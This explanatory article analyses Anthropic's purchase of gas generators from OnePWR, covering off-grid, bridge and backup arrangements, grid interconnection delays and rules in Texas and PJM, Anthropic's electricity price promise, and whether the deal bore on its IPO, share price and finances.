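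A site may have no grid connection, in which case the generators supply it for as long as it operates. The generators may instead serve as bridge power, supplying all the electricity until a grid connection is ready. They may also run alongside the grid, with each providing part of the electricity, or stand by as backup while the grid supplies the site.

The choice matters most when something goes wrong. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. They slow down when demand jumps and speed up when it drops, and the frequency of the current falls or rises with their speed. If the frequency moves too far from its normal level, protective equipment disconnects the generators to prevent damage, which can black out the site.

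Training an AI model makes it harder to keep power supply matched to demand. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so a site's demand can fall and recover by many megawatts every few seconds. PJM, the largest US grid region, serves about 100 gigawatts on a summer day, so a 100-megawatt swing is 0.1 percent of its demand. The same swing is 20 percent of the capacity of an isolated 500-megawatt plant.

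| Arrangement | A generator fails | Demand swings during training | The grid connection arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grid connection | Spare generators take over; if there are too few, Anthropic has to switch off chips | The site's generators and batteries absorb the whole swing | Never, unless Anthropic applies for one later |
| Bridge power | As above, until the grid takes over | As above, until the grid takes over | Anthropic moves, sells or keeps the generators |
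| Alongside the grid | The grid makes up the difference, up to the amount Anthropic has reserved | The grid absorbs most of it, within the utility's limits | The site can grow, because it now has two sources |
| Backup | Nothing happens unless the grid fails too | The grid absorbs most of it, within the utility's limits | The site can open; until then it has no main supply |

An off-grid site needs batteries to supply power until a spare generator starts. Peter Freed, a consultant who directed energy strategy at Meta until 2024, told Heatmap in February 2026 that data centers have always had batteries, which usually last between 90 seconds and five minutes. Some developers of gas-powered sites now add batteries that last two or four hours. Freed said that matching the power quality and reliability of a grid connection with a standalone plant is "extremely complicated."

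Bridge power is the most common plan. According to Freed, almost all on-site gas projects are meant to join the grid eventually, and the generators in the projects he knows of can cover the site's full demand. Amazon's planned 7.65-gigawatt gas plant in West Texas will start with no grid connection, but Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Amazon as saying that the campus is "designed to transition to grid-connected service".

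When the grid connection arrives, the owner has to decide what to do with the generators. VoltaGrid often trucks them to the next project. Anthropic could also keep them as backup and test them for 20 or 30 hours a year, though this would be a poor use of machines that cost $2,000 per kilowatt. Or it could run them alongside the grid. In Freed's example, a site with 500 megawatts of generators gets a 500-megawatt connection and grows to 750 megawatts, and the generators help the utility when demand peaks.

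Fortune's phrase "power autonomy" best describes a site with no grid connection, since no utility could ration or interrupt its supply, but that site would have no other source of power if its own plant failed. With bridge power, the autonomy is temporary and mainly lets the site open sooner. Running the generators alongside the grid is probably the most reliable arrangement, because the site has two sources, but it is less independent. If the generators were only used for backup, Anthropic would rely on a utility for almost the whole year.

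The best guess is that Anthropic will use the OnePWR generators as bridge power, which is the usual arrangement and suits movable generators well. However, SemiAnalysis describes the generation planned for Anthropic's Texas campus as off-grid, so some of the generators could run without a grid connection for many years.

### How long a connection takes

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, warned that data centers' electricity use could double by 2030 and strain power grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The main difficulty is delivering the electricity. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a data center takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. In several large markets, the announced data centers would need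 more power than the entire local system supplies at its peak.

If a grid connection takes four to six years, a site that applied in September 2026 would get one between 2030 and 2032. Generators installed in 2027 or 2028 could power the site for two to five years before then, but Anthropic couldn't move them to another site before about 2030. The same generators can serve fewer sites if the wait for the grid is longer.

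The IEA used satellite measurements to identify 93 large AI data centers under construction, which will need about 50 gigawatts, an average of about 540 megawatts each. The OnePWR generators could run two or three data centers of that size.

The wait is especially uncertain in Texas. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the state's main grid until the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had audited the projects requesting them. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that ERCOT could deny access to projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community.

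ERCOT has requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid* (2026). Data centers account for about 90 percent of this, though many of the requests are probably speculative or duplicates. Even 17 projects that had passed every other check had to go through the audit before they could switch on. ERCOT planned to report on the audit by December 10. It has also said it will miss its April 9, 2027 target for finishing a joint study of its first batch of large projects, and it has not set a new date.

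*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the audit could cost developers up to $15 billion, or about $300 per kilowatt of delayed demand. Generators cost far more than that per kilowatt, so a developer wouldn't buy a gas plant just to avoid the audit. But a developer who already owned generators could open a data center during the pause, because an off-grid site doesn't need ERCOT's approval to connect.

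PJM, which covers 13 states from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midwest as well as Washington, DC, is short of generating capacity as well as power lines. Its auction for the year from June 2027 secured 6.6 gigawatts less than the grid needs for reliable service, according to a June order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026). If Anthropic instead used PJM's grid to power the computing that the OnePWR generators could support, the shortfall would grow by about a fifth.

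A large data center that wants ordinary service from PJM generally has to wait until all the necessary upgrades are finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. On November 16, PJM proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has not yet ruled on the plan. The plan would shorten the study, but utilities would still have to build the lines.

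### Developers who supply themselves

Because of these delays, many developers have decided to build their own plants. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 gigawatts of on-site generation, up from about 90 gigawatts in June (Thomas, 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*). Thomas's firm, Cleanview, tracks more than 100 gas plants intended for data centers.

Far fewer of these plants are running. Thomas writes that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October and that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, but gives no total for either. One of the largest operating plants, at data center company Novva's site in West Jordan, Utah, started only recently. Many of the plants not yet running may never open, since Freed expects only about a tenth of all proposed US data center campuses to reach full size.

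Thomas also reports that Anthropic went from an "insignificant buyer" of on-site gas power to one of the largest over the same few months. The report came out more than two weeks before the Financial Times named Anthropic as the buyer of the OnePWR generators, so Cleanview was probably counting other arrangements, such as the plants for the Texas campus.

### Rules for large users

Senate Bill 6, Texas's main law on large electricity users, passed in 2025 and applies to new connections of 75 megawatts or more. Developers have to pay for studies, provide financial security and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state. In an emergency, ERCOT can order a large site to reduce its demand or switch to its own backup generators. A site with its own generators can obey such an order without shutting down its chips. The law doesn't require new generation for a new connection, though Freed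 told Heatmap that it in effect does.

In July 2026 Texas regulators adopted a rule requiring large data centers to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. Many data centers now switch to their own supply as soon as a disturbance begins, which protects their equipment but can destabilize the grid for other users. On July 22 a fault on one power line in northern Virginia led data centers drawing about 3.8 gigawatts to disconnect, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to Utility Dive. PJM is now considering a similar rule. If Anthropic runs its generators alongside the grid, such rules may prevent it from disconnecting at times when its equipment would allow it to.

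Federal rules are also changing. In October 2025 the Energy Department told FERC, which regulates power transmission between states, to write rules for connecting large users, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). That December FERC found PJM's terms for data centers at power plants inadequate (*Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*, 2026). In June 2026 it ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large users. The orders don't cover ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority, or areas without a regional operator, where White & Case notes that FERC could still act.

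PJM has the most detailed plans for sites with their own generators. A data center there could choose among several kinds of service:

- **Firm service up to a limit.** The site reserves, say, 200 megawatts. PJM has no duty to supply more than that, even if every generator on the site fails.
- **Non-firm service.** The site uses the grid when there is room, at a lower price, and is among the first that PJM cuts off when there isn't.
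- **Interim service.** The site gets interruptible power until the upgrades for ordinary service are complete.

National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) sets out the conditions. A site needs equipment that stops it from drawing more than its limit, and it loses the service if it twice fails to follow PJM's instructions. A customer that chooses firm service can't switch to non-firm for five years. PJM wants to start all these services in June 2029, although FERC has urged it to consider an earlier date. Anthropic should have all the OnePWR generators by then, and a PJM site that opened before the services began would probably have to start without grid power.

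A site that generates all its own electricity can also stay connected to the grid while reserving no power under the non-firm service. It would still depend on the grid to help keep its frequency steady, which is valuable during training. It would also pay, based on its full demand, for the constant small adjustments that keep the grid in balance and for the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

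On-site generators also save less money in PJM than they used to. PJM used to subtract all the demand a customer met with its own generators before calculating that customer's transmission charges. It will now limit the subtraction to 50 megawatts at each location, unless the customer had a contract by December 18, 2025. OnePWR ordered its generators before then, but the exemption seems to be for generators that serve a particular site, so Anthropic probably can't use it.

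PJM had also wanted to give data centers a reason to bring new generating capacity. Its plan would have let it cut power to large users that hadn't matched their demand with new plants, but FERC rejected most of it on October 9 (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. States can still offer incentives. Pennsylvania, for example, gives data centers faster permits if they use new power sources. A growing share of those sources must be clean, from 10 percent in January 2027 to 32 percent in 2035, so gas generators alone wouldn't qualify.

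### The promise to cover price increases

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, including any share that utilities would normally pass on to other customers. It also said it would try to bring enough new generation online to match the data centers' demand. Where new plants aren't ready, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the increase.

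The promise is firm only for data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The computing it rents from SpaceX presumably falls into this category. Anthropic didn't publish a formula for the price effect, and EconoTimes notes that the company's registration statement doesn't estimate how the generator purchase would affect households.

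How much the generators lower this bill depends on how Anthropic uses them. A site with no grid connection needs no grid upgrades and doesn't compete with households for electricity, so Anthropic would owe almost nothing. Using the generators as bridge power postpones most of the cost until the site is connected. Running them alongside the grid can reduce the cost, because a site that switches to its own generators when demand on the grid is high needs a smaller connection and pushes prices up less. Backup generators can do some of this if their permits allow it, but Anthropic would still have to pay for a full-size connection.

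Cutting data centers' peak demand by 1 or 2 percent could lower electricity rates by 0.5 to 2.8 percent, according to a Duke University study cited by Utility Dive. The upper figure looks high for such a small cut, but utilities have to build enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year.

Staying off the grid has a drawback for other customers, though. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that regulated utilities planned to spend $1.1 trillion over five years, largely because of AI, and charge it to their customers. If utilities build for data centers that end up generating their own power, households could pay for lines and plants that nobody needs. A large user that connects and pays its full share can lower other customers' rates by helping to cover fixed costs.

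Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department wants PJM to track whether each large project opens, shrinks or gets canceled, so that the customers whose demand requires new power plants pay for them. If regulators require this, part of Anthropic's voluntary promise will become an ordinary cost of connecting to the grid.

Burning gas on site can also raise other people's costs by pushing up the price of gas. If the generators' 0.3 percent share of US gas use raised the price by the same percentage, from $4 to about $4.01 per MMBtu, US gas users together would pay about $400 million more a year, or a little over a dollar per person. The price could rise two or three times as much at first, because producers need time to respond, and even more where pipelines are full.

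But most of this increase might happen anyway, because utilities would probably burn more gas to supply Anthropic from the grid, though an efficient combined-cycle plant would need less than the on-site generators. The extra cost of generating on site is therefore only part of the $400 million. Anthropic's promise covers electricity prices, so it wouldn't compensate a household whose heating bill went up.

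### What would still depend on the grid

The generators could replace the grid only at sites that Anthropic never connects to it. Even if the order adds to the 2.5 gigawatts of on-site gas that Better Data Center Project expects for Anthropic, on-site gas would power only about a quarter of the company's contracted computing. Most of the remaining power will have to come from the grid.

At sites that use the generators as bridge power, Anthropic would delay its reliance on the grid, possibly into the early 2030s. It would still need to apply for a grid connection now, because waiting until the generators are running could leave it dependent on them for years longer. In Texas, it can't yet know when it will be connected.

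The generators would do the least to free Anthropic from the grid at sites where a cloud company or landlord already arranges the power. Anthropic probably has no contract with the utility at those sites, so it relies on a partner to get the connection and keep the power on.

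## What the purchase told investors

Fortune's headline connects the generators with Anthropic's IPO as well as with autonomy. Anthropic signed the deal about a month before its public filing and seven weeks before it priced the shares. There is little evidence that it signed to help the offering, and no good way to tell whether the deal raised the price investors paid.

### Whether Anthropic bought the generators to help the IPO

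The best argument for this is that investors were likely to ask about power. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the public filing, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook named computing and energy as Anthropic's biggest hurdles. Rolfes distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online", and expected late projects to hurt growth and profit margins. Rolfes wanted the S-1 to show how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and when it would have electricity. If Anthropic expected such questions in the fall, it had a reason to secure generators in September.

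But Anthropic had much the same reason to buy the generators even without an IPO, because it was already short of computing capacity. OnePWR's need for money probably determined when the orders came up for sale.

Investors also had to know about the purchase for it to impress them. Anthropic has announced several large computing deals, but not this one. Piper Sandler left the buyer's name out of its notice, presumably because Anthropic or OnePWR wanted privacy.

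The Financial Times named Anthropic on Sunday, November 8, two days before the company began its roadshow, in which a company and its banks pitch the shares to large investors. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but the newspaper's source for the capacity was one unnamed person, who could have worked for OnePWR, a bank or a supplier. If Anthropic had deliberately leaked the story, it would have taken a serious legal risk for a modest benefit. EconoTimes reports that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story.

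### Publicity limits during an offering

US law discourages a company that is going public from saying much. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it can't offer shares to the general public before it publicly files a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. A confidential draft doesn't count as a public filing, so the strictest limits still applied to Anthropic when it signed the generator deal.

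| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic could say about the offering | What happened with the generators |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 26 | Brief official notices, and private talks with large investors to gauge interest | Anthropic signed; Piper Sandler published its notice without the buyer's name |
| October 26 to November 18 | Spoken offers, and written offers in a prospectus or another document that met SEC conditions | The Financial Times named Anthropic, which declined to comment |
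| November 18 to mid-December | Anthropic could complete the sale, but dealers had to keep providing a prospectus for 25 days | Neither company confirmed the deal |

Anthropic issued its June 1 notice under Rule 135, which limits such announcements to a few basic facts. When it launched the roadshow, Anthropic (2026) said it would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus".

The SEC can delay an offering, and people who bought shares after an unlawful offer can sue for their money back within a year. In 2004, after Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, Google added the interview to its registration statement. Anthropic had more to lose. According to Anthropic (2026), its public offering closed at 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. At $83 each, the shares were worth about $93.5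 billion. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have advised against discussing a new power deal with a newspaper, whatever the reason for the deal.

These limits explain Anthropic's silence in November better than its silence in September. A company preparing an IPO may keep releasing factual business news of the kind it regularly gives customers and suppliers. AMD and Anthropic announced their chip deal in July, after Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft. Anthropic could probably have announced the generators too, although its lawyers might have been more cautious about an unfamiliar type of purchase. It may also have had commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners and gas suppliers can ask for higher prices if they know who is buying, and opponents of a gas plant can organize sooner if they know about it.

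The law also didn't stop Anthropic from describing the deal in its prospectus, where a company is supposed to put facts that matter to investors. EconoTimes reports that the November 2 amendment doesn't identify OnePWR or specify whether the total for committed spending includes the generators. The November 10 amendment probably doesn't name OnePWR either, since Hong quotes the amendment on gas and electrical equipment but relies on the Financial Times for the deal. A final prospectus usually adds little except the price and the figures that depend on it.

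Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the generator deal. That doesn't mean the company was hiding it, because companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the generators cost less than 0.4 percent of what Anthropic has committed to spend. But the omission is the strongest evidence against the idea that the deal served the IPO, since if Anthropic had bought the generators to win over investors, it would have had a strong reason to mention them in the document that all of them receive. Executives could still have discussed the generators at private meetings, though companies usually avoid giving selected investors important facts that are missing from the prospectus.

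### How Anthropic described power to investors

Anthropic described electricity to investors as a limit on growth, because new power sources, transmission lines and grid connections can take years. It gave the long wait for data centers as a reason to commit to them early, as it does under Anthropic Direct. It also warned that relying on gas could raise its costs. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, focused on this warning and described fossil fuels as a threat to Anthropic's spending.

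Only the passage on Anthropic Direct reads like a sales pitch, and it is about buildings and chips. The detailed warnings about gas are among the risk factors, which begin on page 26 of the filing. Marcellus Drilling News says the admission about on-site gas plants was "buried" in a 318-page prospectus.

A risk section is mainly a legal defense. SEC rules require one, and investors can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement or omits an important fact, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Congress gave public companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but excluded IPOs from it. Courts may still dismiss a complaint about an optimistic statement if the company included a specific warning with it. Lawyers therefore try to list everything that could go wrong, in detail.

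Any company planning gas-powered data centers would probably publish similar warnings about pipelines and turbines. Anthropic's warnings show that the company and its lawyers considered power a real problem, but they are weak evidence that it was promoting a solution to investors. SEC staff also discourage companies from softening a risk factor by describing what they have done about the risk, so Anthropic might have left the generators out of its risk factors even if it thought they solved the problem.

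Anthropic's pitch to investors is more likely to appear in the business description and the roadshow. In the roadshow video, chief executive Dario Amodei said AI could bring "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr. He also spoke about managing the technology's risks and running a viable business. The published excerpts don't mention electricity.

### How the share price moved

The news's effect on Anthropic's share price can't be tested in the usual way, by comparing the price before and after the news and adjusting for the rest of the market. The shares didn't trade until 11 days after the Financial Times report, and the earlier versions of the registration statement left the price range blank.

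The report came during a bad month for technology shares. On November 5 a Fortune headline called the sell-off the biggest for tech stocks since Covid and blamed fears of an early end to the data center boom. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026), citing CNBC, lists several more shocks:

- Voters turned against the AI industry in the midterm elections.
- Nvidia ousted its chief executive, Jensen Huang.
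- Investors worried that higher interest rates would make debt unaffordable for data center developers.

Anthropic proposed a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10, then sold the shares at $83 on November 18. It also increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 19 percent more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell, at a price 12 percent above the middle of the range.

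The generator deal is a poor explanation for this increase. Investors could already read about the deal when Anthropic proposed the range, and no important new facts about it seem to have come out over the next eight days.

The increase was also too large for the generators alone to explain. The fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so an extra $5 per share above the top of the range adds about $90 billion to Anthropic's value, about 26 times what the generators cost. If the generators let Anthropic run a gigawatt of computing two years early, the extra revenue might be $26 billion to $46 billion at the third quarter's rate, before any costs. Even the top of this generous estimate is only about half of the increase.

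On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, fell to around $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent that day. US indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reports that markets priced in a 94 percent chance of a December interest rate increase.

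*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) values the company lower at $97 a share than other outlets did at $83, probably because it uses a narrower share count.

Anthropic's shares fell the next day as the technology sell-off continued, according to AP's *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026). They were still falling on November 23, while other AI companies' shares surged. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) asked whether Anthropic's shares were headed for $75 or even $50.

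Anthropic's shares recovered quickly. They gained 10.98 percent on November 27, their best day until then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports a further gain of 15.86 percent on the next trading day, which brought the two-day rise to almost 29 percent. On December 3 the shares rose another 8.3 percent to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

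*Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives that day's closing price as $119.68, but EconoTimes published the article about three hours before the market closed, so the figure is probably a midday price. It is about 44 percent above the IPO price.

The late November gains were much larger than the market's, so investors probably had reasons specific to Anthropic. But no major news about the generators came out on those days. EconoTimes' report on the December 3 high mentions investors weighing developments in cryptography, not power.

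### The reasons investors gave

Analysts and investors who commented on the IPO don't credit the generators either. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. saw "strong appetite" for the shares and a win for the technology sector, but these remarks don't explain the demand.

Skeptics had more specific reasons. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, who thought the valuation was too high given uncertainty about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could fend off competitors. It also reports advice from Ken Fisher of Fisher Investments, who said investors often get a better chance to buy long after an IPO. Neither is reported as mentioning power supply.

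Moadel looked for explanations in Anthropic's governance and the supply of shares. Ordinary shareholders have little control because the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can choose most of the board. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until next spring, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some investors may therefore expect more selling later.

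Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to the industry's debts and how far Anthropic is from profitability, and notes that the company's market value was far below the $2 trillion once expected.

Ortutay reports that Texas and Georgia had just elected governors who promised to stop new data center construction. Generators can make up for a missing grid connection, but Anthropic would still need permission to build. A ban in Texas could particularly hurt the company, which plans its flagship campus there, though it might be able to move the OnePWR generators to another state.

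Analysts at the banks selling the IPO may still publish more detailed opinions on power. They customarily wait 25 days before publishing research on the company. Rijo counts 22 banks on the cover of Anthropic's filing, and their analysts would normally start publishing in mid-December.

### Anthropic's finances before the IPO

Anthropic's third-quarter results gave investors much larger numbers to consider, including revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter and about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying $5 billion for short-term computing.

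Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Oreskovic. Subtracting the $80.7 billion that Rijo reports for the first half leaves about $23 billion for the third quarter. Most of the nine-month loss comes from the accounting for convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. When a company becomes more valuable, the shares it may owe noteholders do too, and it may have to record that increase as a loss without paying any cash.

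Anthropic's cash needs are still a concern. The company has $6.2 billion of debt, which it calls "substantial", according to Ortutay. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly or raise money from investors.

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the IPO before fees, and strategic partners agreed to invest another $26 billion. Together this would cover about 20 months of commitments at the coming year's rate, even if Anthropic had no revenue. The generators cost about 3 percent of that total. The money helps Anthropic pay for them, but it is less clear how the purchase helped Anthropic sell shares.

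A longer-term problem is that Anthropic has committed to buy computing for many years, while many of its customers can reduce their usage or cancel with little or no notice. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has offered them lower prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 15 percent of the commitments due in the year after September.

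So far, customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That growth can't continue for long, but it helps explain why investors accepted such large commitments.

### Two readings for shareholders

The bullish reading is that the generators protect Anthropic's growth. If they let a site open on time, Anthropic can sell more computing and rent less at short notice, which would help with both problems Rolfes described. The generators are also easier to resell than a 20-year lease on a building that suits only AI.

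A bearish investor could conclude that Anthropic is taking on work it would rather leave to suppliers. It has paid or promised $3.4 billion before the generators bring in any revenue. The purchase could also raise doubts about Anthropic's partners, since Anthropic stepped in when OnePWR couldn't finance its own order.

Anthropic would most need to resell the generators if demand for AI fell and its customers left, but other AI companies would probably be selling generators then too, which would lower the resale price. Even if it got back only half of what it paid, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion, or roughly 1.5 percent of the money it raised in November.

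The bullish reading of the purchase is more convincing while demand exceeds Anthropic's capacity, because a delay in getting power can easily cost more than reselling the generators at a loss. But the last machines should arrive around late 2028, and customers who can cancel this month have made few commitments to buy computing that far ahead.
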